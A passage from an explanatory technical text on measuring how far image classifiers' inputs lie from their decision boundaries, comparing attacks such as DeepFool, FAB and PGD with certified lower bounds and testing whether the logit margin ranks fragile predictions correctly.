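2. Divide each gap by the norm of its gradient. If the scores were linear, this would be the distance to the boundary with that rival.
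3. Choose the rival with the smallest distance and step to its linearised boundary.
4. Stop if the predicted class has changed. Otherwise, repeat from the new point.

The steps add up to one change to the input, and the size of that change is the estimate of the input margin.

For example, suppose a two-class classifier predicts the sign of f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1. Its decision boundary is the circle of radius 1 around the origin, so the point (2, 0) is at distance 1 from the boundary. The gradient of f at any point is (2x₁, 2x₂).

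| Step | Starting point | Score | Length of gradient | Length of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 2 | (1.25, 0) | 0.5625 | 2.5 | 0.225 |
| 3 | (1.025, 0) | 0.0506 | 2.05 | 0.025 |

The three steps add up to 0.9997, which leaves the point just outside the circle with its class unchanged. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that their method often ends almost exactly on the boundary, so they lengthen the total change by 2%. Here that gives 1.02, which crosses the circle and is a valid upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

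The first step alone would have given a distance of 0.75, which is too small. From the point (0.5, 0), the first step is too large. The score there is −0.75 and the gradient has length 1, so the step is again 0.75 and lands at (1.25, 0), beyond the boundary. DeepFool stops there because the class has changed, so it estimates the distance as 0.75, but the true distance is 0.5.

Both errors occur because the one-step estimate divides the size of the score by the slope at the starting point, while the true distance is the size of the score divided by the average slope along the shortest path to the boundary. From (2, 0), the slope starts at 4 and averages 3 on the way to the circle, and from (0.5, 0), it starts at 1 and averages 1.5. The one-step estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound unless someone checks that the step changes the class.

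On image classifiers, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. For GoogLeNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the average change was only 0.19% of the image's l2 length. They also compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step. DeepFool's changes were 3.5 to 25 times smaller in l2. Part of that gap comes from the choice of norm, because changing every pixel adds up to a large l2 length. In l-infinity, DeepFool's changes were about two to three times smaller.

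DeepFool may not find the nearest point on the boundary, because each step moves towards the linearised boundary closest to the current point, regardless of where the search began. For example, if the boundary is the ellipse x₁²/4 + x₂² = 1 and the search starts at (2, 1), DeepFool converges to a point 0.566 away, though the nearest point is 0.558 away. The difference is small here, but it can be large in a network.

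### Finding smaller changes

Croce and Hein designed their attack, FAB, to correct this. It uses the same linearised boundary but differs from DeepFool in four ways:

- It projects the original input onto the linearised boundary as well as the current point, and moves to a weighted average of the two, which keeps the search near the original.
- It finds the closest point on the linearised boundary that is still a valid image. DeepFool ignores the limits on pixel values and cuts off any excess afterwards.
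- When the class changes, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues the search.
- It ends with a short search along the line between the original and the best point found, and it can repeat the whole process from random starting points.

The third change helps in the circle example. After DeepFool's step from (0.5, 0) to (1.25, 0), FAB would move back to (1.175, 0) and linearise again. If we ignore the small overshoot FAB adds to each step, the next point is (1.013, 0), which is still on the other side of the circle, so the upper bound falls from 0.75 to 0.513.

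Croce and Hein compared attacks by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly when an attack may change each one by up to ε. A weak attack leaves this figure too high. For l2 changes, robust accuracy averaged 56.1% under DeepFool and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts, across six networks and five values of ε on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In the worst case, DeepFool's figure was 91.4 percentage points above the strongest attack's, so for nearly every input DeepFool had missed a small change that causes an error.

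Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the other relevant attack. It takes a fixed number of steps in the direction that most increases the network's training loss and keeps the total change within ε. A run shows only whether PGD found a successful change within ε, so measuring a distance requires runs at several values of ε. The result also depends on the size of the logits. At ε = 8/255 in l-infinity, PGD left one network with an accuracy of 90.2%. After Croce and Hein divided the network's logits by a million, which does not move the decision boundary, PGD reduced the accuracy to 12.9%, or to 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling.

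PGD failed on the original network because very large logits make the gradient of the loss so small that the computer rounds it to zero. FAB divides a gap between logits by the gradient of that gap, so the scale of the logits cancels, as it does in the formula for a flat boundary.

No attack is best everywhere. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a large set of photographs, PGD did slightly better than FAB in l2 and l-infinity. The size of any successful change is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, so one can run several attacks and keep the smallest result, but this can be slow. FAB with 100 restarts took about 12 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and its standard version needs a gradient for every class at every step. For datasets with many classes, Croce and Hein offer a version that targets one likely rival class at a time.

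### Lower bounds

The simplest lower bound on the distance to the boundary uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. If a network's logits have a Lipschitz constant of 10 in l2, moving the input by a distance d moves the logit vector by at most 10d. When the logit vector moves by m, the gap between two logits shrinks most if the larger falls by m/√2 and the smaller rises by m/√2, which reduces the gap by √2 × m. Moving the input by d therefore reduces any gap by at most 10√2 × d.

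If the logit margin is 3, every rival is at least 3 behind, and the prediction cannot change within a distance of

3 / (10√2) ≈ 0.21

Multiplying the logits by ten multiplies both the margin and the constant by ten, so the bound stays the same.

A good constant is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the layers together is easy, but the result can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first feature and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1 and the certified radius comes out four times too small. In a network with many layers, such errors multiply. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama made the bound more useful in 2018 by building it into training, so that the network learns to have large logit margins relative to its constant.

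A constant that holds everywhere can also be larger than the slope near a particular input. For the circle, no constant works for the whole plane, because the slope increases without limit away from the origin. But within 0.58 of the point (2, 0), the slope is at most 2 × 2.58 = 5.16, so the score cannot fall from 3 to zero in a distance shorter than 3/5.16 = 0.58. This certified radius and DeepFool's upper bound place the true distance between 0.58 and 1.02.

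Exact verification can close such a gap. For a ReLU network and a chosen ε, a solver treats whether each unit is on or off as a binary variable. It either finds an input change within ε that alters the predicted class or proves that none exists. Repeating this with different values of ε narrows the range containing the distance as far as one likes. The solver can skip many on-off patterns because some units stay on or stay off for every change within ε. A larger ε leaves more units undecided, and each of these can double the computation.

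Faster programs compute a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer, instead of searching the patterns. They then check that the predicted class has the highest score throughout these ranges. Their proofs are valid, but the ranges widen from layer to layer, so the certified radius may be much smaller than the true distance.

Croce and Hein say exact methods require too much computation for large networks with ordinary training. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*) still call an exact solution infeasible for deep networks and measure distances with an attack instead.

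**Randomised smoothing** works on much larger networks, because it only needs to run them. It replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one. To classify an input, the program adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common class. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each feature, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if p is above 1/2, the smoothed prediction cannot change within an l2 distance of

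σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The worst case is a flat boundary. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the input is 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary and has to move that far before the copies split evenly. With σ = 0.5, this gives a certified radius of 1.16.

The program has to estimate p from a sample, which limits the radius it can prove. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same class, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is about 2.5σ. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises to only 3.8σ. A larger σ also increases the possible radius, but the added noise hides detail that the network needs to classify correctly.

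The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, whose boundary differs from the original network's, so it isn't a lower bound on the original network's input margin. Its radius is also an l2 distance. A radius of 1.16 would not cover every l-infinity change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image, because such a change can have an l2 size of 1.7.

### Choosing labels by the smallest perturbation

Ducoffe and Precioso (2018), in *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, used DeepFool to estimate the input margin for margin sampling. In each round, they trained a network on the labelled images, ran DeepFool on a random part of the unlabelled pool, and requested labels for the images that DeepFool needed to change least to alter the network's prediction. They added each chosen image and its altered copy to the training set with the same label.

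They tested the method on MNIST with LeNet5, a small image network, and averaged the test accuracy over five trials:

| Labels | DeepFool distance | Random | Entropy | CoreSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.8% | 77.6% | 58.0% | 78.9% |
| 1,000 | 98.0% | 95.3% | 96.4% | 98.0% |

The DeepFool method was well ahead with 100 labels, but with 1,000 it tied with CoreSet, which does not use the boundary. The method also did well on the other datasets, but it did not always beat random selection, although Ducoffe and Precioso say it did. On photographs of shoes and handbags, LeNet5 with 100 labels reached 94.6% with their method and 95.5% with random selection.

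It's hard to tell how much of the gain came from choosing images near the boundary. The altered copies doubled the number of training images per label, and training on such copies can help by itself. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained four existing networks for five more passes over altered copies of their training images, the test error fell slightly in all four. Ducoffe and Precioso did not test their selection rule without the copies. They also didn't compare it with ordinary margin sampling, so the experiment doesn't show that an estimated distance chooses better images than the margin score, which takes much less computation.

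The method assumes that an altered copy still shows the same thing as the original. Ducoffe and Precioso treat this as true by definition and write that the copies cannot corrupt the training set. The assumption is reasonable for most photographs, where the changes are tiny, but less safe for MNIST, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the average DeepFool change had a fifth of the image's norm. When they doubled or tripled the changes, a 1 could actually become a 7, and networks trained on the resulting images became less robust. Ducoffe and Precioso select the images that need the smallest changes, which makes the assumption safer, but some of those images may be close to the boundary because they are ambiguous to people too.

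Images chosen for one network sometimes help train another. Ducoffe and Precioso trained a larger network, VGG8, on 1,000 labelled MNIST images chosen for LeNet5, along with their copies. It reached 97.8% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for random images. On a dataset of sketches, images chosen for VGG8 gave LeNet5 no advantage over random ones.

Later work gives little reason to prefer the method today. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues in the previous section, a rule that also picks images needing the smallest adversarial change gave less robust networks than random sampling when used with adversarial training. The method is also slow. Ducoffe and Precioso needed 127 seconds to choose ten images out of 800, although CoreSet, their main competitor, took 785 to 892 seconds. At 127 seconds per 800 images, ranking all 60,000 MNIST training images would take over two and a half hours per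 round. Newer hardware would shorten this, but DeepFool would still need several gradients per image, whereas the logit margin needs none.

Adding altered copies is not possible for text, because a slightly changed list of numbers may not correspond to any sentence. *Active Sentence Learning by Adversarial Uncertainty Sampling in Discrete Space* (Ru, Feng and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea by working with a language model's internal representations. The method uses DeepFool or another attack to push a labelled sentence's representation to the boundary, then looks for unlabelled sentences with nearby representations. It adds random sentences to these and keeps the sentences with the highest entropy from the combined set.

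This made selection with DeepFool 14 to 52 times faster than computing the entropy of the whole pool. The effect on accuracy was mixed. With 2% of the labels in a dataset of film reviews, the DeepFool version reached 88.7% accuracy, against 87.8% for random sampling and 87.7% for entropy. With 6% of the labels, it reached 89.8%, the same as random sampling and below the 90.4% for entropy.

### Giving near-boundary examples more weight

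Estimated distances can also guide training when every example already has a label. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) proposes GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to examples close to the boundary. The weighting is meant to make better use of a network's limited capacity. Networks that easily fit all their ordinary training images still make many errors on adversarial versions of them after 100 passes through the data. As training progresses, more images become hard to attack, and these may take up capacity that the network needs for the vulnerable ones.

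Ordinary training already gives some extra weight to images near the boundary, because their loss is larger. Zhang and colleagues argue that this works less well in adversarial training, since the network learns specifically to prevent large losses. They therefore add explicit weights.

To estimate the distance, GAIRAT counts the PGD steps an image survives before the network misclassifies it. Call this count κ and the maximum number of steps K. One of their weighting rules is

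w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5 × (1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

where λ is a setting that shifts the curve. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that the network already misclassifies has κ = 0 and a weight of almost 1. An image that survives five steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that survives all ten has a weight of 0.000045, or about 22,000 times less than the first. GAIRAT then rescales the weights so that they average 1. It begins with a period of equal weights, because distances to an untrained boundary mean little.

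Zhang and colleagues tested GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 with a large network. At the end of training, the network's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 46.7% with ordinary adversarial training and 53.8% with GAIRAT. Accuracy on unaltered images was only 1.1 percentage points lower with GAIRAT, at 85.5% compared with 86.6%.

Much of the gain disappeared under a different attack. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT and ran PGD with the logits multiplied by ten. Robust accuracy fell to 43.9%, below the 46.7% reported for ordinary adversarial training. Multiplying the logits does not move the boundary, so the vulnerable images were already close to it and the first attack had failed to push them across. The same scaling weakened the attack on ordinary adversarial training, so the lower of that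 method's two accuracies comes from unscaled PGD.

This probably happens because, when a network gives many classes similar probabilities, the gradient of the loss mixes the directions towards all of them, so PGD may not move towards the nearest boundary. Multiplying the logits concentrates the probability on the leading classes and gives PGD a clearer direction. Hitaj and colleagues found that running PGD for more steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so increasing only the number of steps would not have revealed the weakness.

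GAIRAT is especially vulnerable to this problem because PGD also sets its weights. If PGD fails to find a short route to the boundary, the image gets a high step count and so almost no weight. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method defends well against PGD but less well against some other attacks. Weighting by the true distance might still help, but nobody can compute that distance at this scale.

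In 2021, Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed another measure, the probabilistic margin. They objected that a step count can take only a few values and may depend on the route the attack follows. One version of their margin is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class, computed on the unaltered image. This version is continuous and needs no attack, but it measures a difference in scores instead of estimating distance, so it depends on how well scores track distance.

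### How the boundary moves during training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, found that training mostly moves the boundary closer to the training images, although one might expect it to push the boundary away. They used DeepFool to estimate the input margins of 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images after every epoch, or pass through the training data. For a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the average margin rose sharply in the first epoch and then declined over the remaining 39. Training and test images had about the same margins.

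The margins shrank even while the error on test images was still falling, so overfitting doesn't explain the shrinkage well. Mickisch and colleagues also reject the idea that the networks lacked the capacity for both high accuracy and large margins, since adversarial training kept the margins larger in networks of the same design. That argument is weaker, because it rules out a trade-off only if the adversarially trained networks were just as accurate, and adversarial training often lowers accuracy.

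Part of the movement may come from the network correcting its mistakes. The training loss penalises misclassified images, so training pulls the boundary towards them. Most images that the network misclassified in one epoch had also been misclassified in the epoch before, and their margins shrank steadily until the boundary passed some of them. Those images were then classified correctly but with very small margins, which lowered the average margin of correctly classified images. Mickisch and colleagues think this explains only some of the decline, because the margins of correctly classified images seemed to shrink more generally.

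These measurements are upper bounds, so the distances late in training are more certain than the early ones. A small DeepFool change late in training proves that the boundary is close, but a large one after the first epoch may only mean that DeepFool failed to find a smaller change. In that case, the true distance declined less than the measurements suggest. Mickisch and colleagues recommend checking the distances with stronger attacks or with lower bounds from verification.

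Adversarial training replaced half the images in every batch with PGD examples. The average margin on Fashion-MNIST then fell much less than in ordinary training. On MNIST it rose slightly, and the average l2 margin was nearly twice as large as after ordinary training. PGD had limited its changes in the l-infinity norm, so the benefit carried over to another norm, at least on these simple datasets. Misclassified images still moved closer to the boundary, as they did in ordinary training.

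Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training increased the distance to the boundary on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the shortest change that alters the class, then the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly from one direction to the next, and in random directions between them the boundary was usually not much further away. A small input margin on these images therefore means that the boundary is close in many directions, so an attack that misses the shortest change may still find one nearly as short.

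Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter. The training method affected distance and curvature more than the network's design or accuracy did. A flatter boundary suits methods such as DeepFool because the linear approximation they use stays accurate over a longer distance.

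## The logit margin as a substitute for the distance

FAB with 100 restarts takes about 12 seconds to estimate the input margin of one CIFAR-10 image, while the logit margin is available as soon as the network makes its prediction. The logit margin is not a distance, so it doesn't measure how much an input can change before the prediction changes. But finding the most fragile predictions only requires ranking them correctly.

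The logit margin can substitute for an input's distance to the decision boundary only if it tracks the distance to the boundary in the network's last internal representation, and that distance tracks the distance in input space.

### The distance in feature space

The last layer is a linear classifier with weights w_i for the predicted class i and w_j for a rival j, so the formula for flat boundaries gives the exact distance from the representation to a tie:

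distance to the tie with j = (logit of i − logit of j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖_q

The feature-space margin is the smallest of these distances over all rivals.

Suppose the logits for classes A, B and C are 5.0, 4.0 and 3.6. The difference between the weight vectors of A and B has norm 0.5, and the difference between those of A and C has norm 2. The distance to the tie with B is 1.0/0.5 = 2.0, and the distance to the tie with C is 1.4/2 = 0.7. The feature-space margin is therefore 0.7, and the nearest class is C, although B has the second-highest logit.

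This can reverse the order of two predictions. If a second input has logits of 5.0, 4.4 and 2.0, its logit margin is 0.6, compared with 1.0 for the first input. The second input's distances are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and 3.0/2 = 1.5, so its feature-space margin is the smaller of these, 1.2. It has a smaller logit margin than the first input but is further from the boundary.

The logit margin and the feature-space margin rank examples in the same order if every pair of weight vectors is the same distance C apart. The class with the nearest boundary is then the runner-up, and the feature-space margin is the logit margin divided by C.

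### From feature space to the input

As with the circular boundary earlier, the input margin is a gap between scores divided by its average slope along the shortest path to the boundary. If the class on the other side is the runner-up, this gap is the logit margin:

input margin = logit margin / average slope along the path

Suppose one image has a logit margin of 2 and an average slope of 50 per unit of distance, and another has a logit margin of 3 and an average slope of 100. Their input margins are 0.04 and 0.03, so the image with the larger logit margin is closer to the boundary. Ranking by logit margin works only if the slopes are similar enough across inputs.

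*Neural Expansion* (2026) gives a bound with the same dependence for movement in a fixed direction. The distance to the boundary is at least the logit margin minus an allowance for linear approximation error, all divided by the sum of the rates at which the two logits that tie at the boundary change. With a logit margin of 2, an allowance of 0.4 and rates of 15 and 5, the boundary is at least 1.6/20 = 0.08 away. If the rates are a quarter as large, it is at least 0.32 away.

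Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the logit margin will follow the input margin if the layers before the last one locally multiply all distances by about the same factor. These layers usually turn thousands of pixel values into a few hundred numbers, so they can't scale distances equally in every direction. But the hypothesis only needs to hold for directions that lead straight to the boundary.

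To check the hypothesis, they measured the distance in feature space between each image and its nearest adversarial example. This distance correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin. Both correlations fit the hypothesis, but neither shows that the scale factor is constant, and moderate variation in it would be enough to reverse the order of images with similar margins.

### Margin consistency

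Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if, for every two inputs x₁ and x₂,

input margin of x₁ ≤ input margin of x₂ exactly when logit margin of x₁ ≤ logit margin of x₂

Margin consistency is provably necessary and sufficient for the logit margin to detect fragile predictions perfectly. Call a prediction fragile at ε if its input margin is at most ε. If the network is margin-consistent, then for any finite set of inputs and any ε, some threshold λ on the logit margin perfectly separates the fragile predictions from the rest. Conversely, if such a threshold always exists, the network is margin-consistent.

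To prove the first half, let λ be the logit margin of the fragile input with the largest input margin. The other fragile inputs have input margins no larger than that, so by consistency their logit margins are at most λ. The non-fragile inputs have larger input margins, so their logit margins are above λ.

To prove the second half, it is enough to find one pair of inputs in which the input with the smaller input margin has the larger logit margin. Suppose x₁ has an input margin of 9/255 and a logit margin of 1.5, while x₂ has an input margin of 5/255 and a logit margin of 2.0. At ε = 8/255, only x₂ is fragile, but any logit-margin threshold high enough to flag x₂ also flags x₁.

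The published proof does not cover two inputs with equal input margins but different logit margins. Such a pair violates the definition, but no value of ε requires a threshold to separate them. The theorem still holds for a network with continuous logits over the whole input space. Moving the input with the larger logit margin slightly towards the boundary makes its input margin the smaller of the two while its logit margin is still the larger, so the pair is then in the wrong order.

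The theorem nearly restates the definition, since perfect detection at every ε amounts to the logit margin and the input margin putting examples in the same order. Detection at a single ε requires much less, because the order within the fragile group and within the robust group doesn't matter. The theorem also doesn't give the value of λ, and finding it requires estimates of the input margin for at least some examples.

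Real networks are only partly consistent, and Ngnawé and colleagues measure the degree of consistency with Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of pairs that are in the same order under both margins minus the share that are in opposite orders. A correlation of 1 means perfect consistency. Ignoring ties, 0.75 means that 87.5% of pairs are in the same order, and 0.28 means that 64% are.

### Why a Lipschitz bound is not enough

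Ngnawé and colleagues point out that a limit on how fast the logits can change does not guarantee margin consistency. Suppose no gap between two logits can change by more than 10 per unit of distance. An input at distance 0.1 from the boundary then has a logit margin of at most 1, and an input at distance 0.3 has one of at most 3. Their actual margins could be 0.9 and 0.5, which are within these limits, but then the input closer to the boundary has the larger margin.

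The limit only rules out a large logit margin close to the boundary. In *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, Khazem (2026) proves a lower bound on the input margin using a Lipschitz constant that holds only around each input. That constant can differ between inputs, so ranking them by logit margin may not even give the same order as ranking them by the bound.

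Guaranteeing that the logit margin ranks some pairs of inputs correctly by distance also requires a lower limit on the logit margin. Suppose it is always between 5 and 10 times the input's distance from the boundary. Then an input more than twice as far from the boundary as another must have the larger logit margin. Pairs whose distances differ by a smaller factor could still be in the wrong order. Ordinary Lipschitz constraints provide no lower limit, because a network that satisfies them can have almost equal logits over a wide region.

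### Tests on robustly trained networks

Since theory doesn't guarantee margin consistency, Ngnawé and colleagues tested for it in 19 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 13 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Most of the networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist adversarial examples. The researchers used FAB, with no limit on the size of the change, to estimate the input margins of all 10,000 test images, then compared these with the logit margins. They also ran smaller tests with l2 changes and with ImageNet.

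The table gives the range of results in each group. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen fragile prediction has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Networks | Number | ε | Rank correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 19 | 8/255 | 0.28 to 0.82 | 67.5% to 97.9% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 13 | 8/255 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 94.4% to 98.0% |
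| CIFAR-10, l2 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 95.6% to 99.0% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 5 | 4/255 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 91.0% to 96.3% |

Two networks account for the low values in the first row. The other 17 had correlations of at least 0.68 and AUROCs above 92%. The logit margin is therefore a good way to find fragile predictions in most robustly trained networks.

The AUROC looks better than the correlation partly because it is an easier test. It compares only pairs of predictions on opposite sides of ε, many of which have very different input margins, while the correlation also counts pairs that are almost equally far from the boundary.

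A high AUROC can still come with many false alarms. A threshold that catches 95% of the fragile predictions also flags 12% to 33% of the robust ones, depending on the network and leaving out the two exceptions. If 500 of 1,000 predictions are fragile, it catches 475 of them and flags about 60 to 165 robust ones. This is good enough for choosing which predictions to examine with a slow attack or a verifier, but it doesn't guarantee that an unflagged prediction is robust.

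On CIFAR-10, the logit margin threshold that catches 95% of the predictions that are fragile at 8/255 was 1.20 for one network and 11.04 for another. A prediction with a margin of 3 would be flagged as fragile in the second network but not in the first. Each network therefore needs its own threshold, set by attacking a sample of images.

**Unequal weights matter little.** Ngnawé and colleagues repeated the test on 26 of the 32 networks, using the exact feature-space margin instead of the logit margin. The AUROC rose from 67.5% to 70.8% in the worst network and changed by at most one percentage point in the others. Most of the remaining disagreement must therefore arise between the input and the representation, where the slope varies.

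One argument for the logit margin is that it avoids the search for the nearest rival, but that search takes little extra time. The norms ‖w_i − w_j‖ are fixed once training ends, so a program can compute them once and store them. With 1,000 classes there are only 499,500 norms, and each new prediction needs 999 subtractions and 999 divisions.

The share of a network's predictions that survive an attack, its robust accuracy, does not indicate whether the logit margin can identify those predictions. One of the two exceptions resists attacks on 63.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images, which makes it one of the most robust networks in the test. A CIFAR-100 network with a robust accuracy of only 19% had a correlation of 0.83.

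Margin consistency can also reduce the computation needed to measure robust accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked a random sample of up to 500 images and chose the logit threshold that best reproduced the sample's robust accuracy. They then counted the correctly classified images in the whole test set with logit margins above this threshold. For most networks, 300 images were enough to bring the average error below 2 percentage points. Individual errors affect this estimate less than they affect detection, because a fragile image counted as robust can cancel out a robust image counted as fragile. The estimate was still inaccurate for the two exceptions.

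### The exceptions and a learned margin

Both exceptions were networks trained with methods designed to enlarge input margins. The network from Ding and colleagues (2020) had a correlation of 0.28, and the one from Xu and colleagues (2023) had a correlation of 0.43. Catching 95% of the fragile predictions in these networks meant also flagging 83% of the robust ones, so the logit margin was almost useless as a filter at that detection rate.

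It's not clear why these methods weaken the connection. They may do so by making many input margins similar. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes a related method, the large-margin loss of Elsayed and colleagues, in which a correctly classified example adds to the loss only if its estimated margin is below a target. Such training could leave many margins close to the target, so that small differences decide their order, and the loss doesn't require the logits to reproduce those differences. This can't be the whole explanation, because a network that Ding and colleagues trained for l2 changes had a correlation of 0.66 and an AUROC of 95.9%.

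Ngnawé and colleagues then asked whether the representation still contained the information that the logit margin was missing. They trained a small network with five layers to predict the input margin from the representation. Its training data were 5,000 randomly chosen training images with input margins estimated by an attack, of which they set aside 1,000 for validation. They call its output a pseudo-margin:

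| Network | Score | Rank correlation | AUROC | Robust predictions flagged when catching 95% of fragile ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| Ding and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 88.5% | 51.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 93.7% | 33.0% |

The improvement shows that the representation contains information about the distance that the last layer does not preserve in the logit margin. It also makes it unlikely that random errors in the estimated distances alone caused the low correlations, because the small network could not have learned to predict such errors for new images.

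The pseudo-margin is still less consistent than the ordinary logit margin was in the other 30 networks. It also requires thousands of attacks before it can be used. At 12 seconds per image, estimating 5,000 input margins takes almost 17 hours, although an attack with fewer restarts would be faster. After that, each new prediction requires only one extra run of a small network.

### Ordinary networks

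These tests required robustly trained networks. In an ordinary network, an l-infinity change of 8/255 can alter nearly every prediction, leaving almost no robust predictions to separate from the fragile ones. A smaller ε avoids this problem, but the logit margin may still be a poor guide if the slopes vary more than in robustly trained networks.

*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on this from 42 pretrained image networks. The main test allowed l2 changes of up to 0.25, and another allowed l-infinity changes of up to 0.375/255, about a twentieth of the usual limit. For each correctly classified image, they divided the logit margin by the largest drop in the margin that a linear approximation predicts within the limit ε, which is ε times the dual norm of the margin's gradient. If the ratio is above 1, the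 approximation predicts that the image will keep its class.

The ratio corrects for the slope at the image, but the slope can change away from it. Suppose an image has a logit margin of 3 and a predicted drop of 2, so its ratio is 1.5. A single step in the predicted direction might lower the margin by only 1.4, because the slope flattens. A longer search could find another direction that lowers it by 3.4, which is enough to change the class.

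Huang and colleagues found both effects in real networks. In one network, they selected images with ratios between 1 and 4 for which a 10-step PGD attack had lowered the margin by about as much as the linear approximation predicted. Among images for which a single step had also achieved most of the predicted drop, 91.7% kept their class under a 200-step attack, compared with only 33.3% of those for which the single step had fallen far short. So even the logit margin and the local slope together leave much of the distance undetermined. The researchers did not compare logit margins with input margins image by image, so their results don't give a rank correlation for ordinary networks.

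### Attacks as the ground truth

The same study shows how much the labels "fragile" and "robust" can depend on the attack. For one of the 42 networks, ViT-B/16, 60.1% of the correct predictions survived PGD with 10 steps, but only 8.4% survived with 200. Anyone who used the 10-step attack to label predictions for testing a detector would wrongly label more than half of this network's correct predictions as robust. In 17 of the 42 networks, survival was at least 20 percentage points lower with 200 steps than with 10.

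Huang and colleagues also compared four robustly trained networks with ordinary ones of the same design. Increasing the attack from 10 to 200 steps did not lower survival for any of the four. This suggests that attacks are more reliable on robustly trained networks, the kind in which margin consistency has been found, though the changes allowed were small for such networks.

Ngnawé and colleagues checked their own distance estimates against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes FAB. For each network, they compared the robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the share of predictions that were correct and had an estimated input margin above 8/255. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. This supports their estimate of how many predictions are fragile at ε = 8/255, but it doesn't test whether they ranked the distances correctly.

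Random errors in the distances would normally lower the measured correlation. But FAB computes its steps from the gaps between logits, so its errors may be related to the logit margin, which could raise the measured correlation instead. Exact verification on a small network would show how large this effect is.

### Collapse late in training

Long training could remove the information the logit margin depends on. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) describes neural collapse, a pattern that can appear when training continues after the training error reaches about zero. The representations of each class's training examples gather around their average, the class averages spread out evenly, and the last layer's weight vectors line up with those averages.

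Collapse spreads the weight vectors evenly, so they are all the same distance apart and the logit margin becomes exactly proportional to the feature-space margin. But if collapse also gives all the training images in a class the same representation, they have the same logit margin, which then can't be used to rank them even though their input margins differ.

Ngnawé and colleagues acknowledge this danger but note that collapse is never quite complete in practice. They argue that the small remaining differences from the class average carry the information about distance. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also gives some reason to worry less, because in its experiments the collapse either did not happen or happened only after the usual number of training epochs. It also cites earlier work that found collapse on training examples but not on new ones, so ranking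 training images by logit margin is riskier than ranking new inputs.

In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent collapse in networks that classify slides of lung tissue. They added one term to the training loss that organises the representations by class and another that preserves finer differences between tissue patterns. They report rank correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, which they describe as measuring agreement between the feature space and the logits. This agreement is weak evidence that the logit margin follows the distance to the decision boundary in input space, because the feature-space margin is itself a logit gap divided by a norm.

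### Inputs from other sources

Ngnawé and colleagues report correlations only for test images of the same kind as the training images. A network's slopes may be different on blurred or foggy photographs, and a threshold set on clear ones would then miss more fragile predictions or raise more false alarms.

They did find that the adversarial examples produced by FAB had much smaller logit margins than the detection thresholds, so the thresholds would flag nearly all of them. This is expected because FAB ends close to the boundary. But an attacker who keeps pushing the image past the boundary can give the wrong class a large logit margin.

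## What a small margin says about errors and altered inputs

An attack searches for the worst change to an input within some limit, but most inputs change in more ordinary ways, such as when a website compresses a photograph or someone mistypes a question. A small margin might identify the predictions that such changes would alter. People also use small margins to look for mistakes, although a prediction can be wrong even when it is far from the decision boundary. Kalita and Singh tested both uses on image classifiers in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026).

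### Six mild alterations

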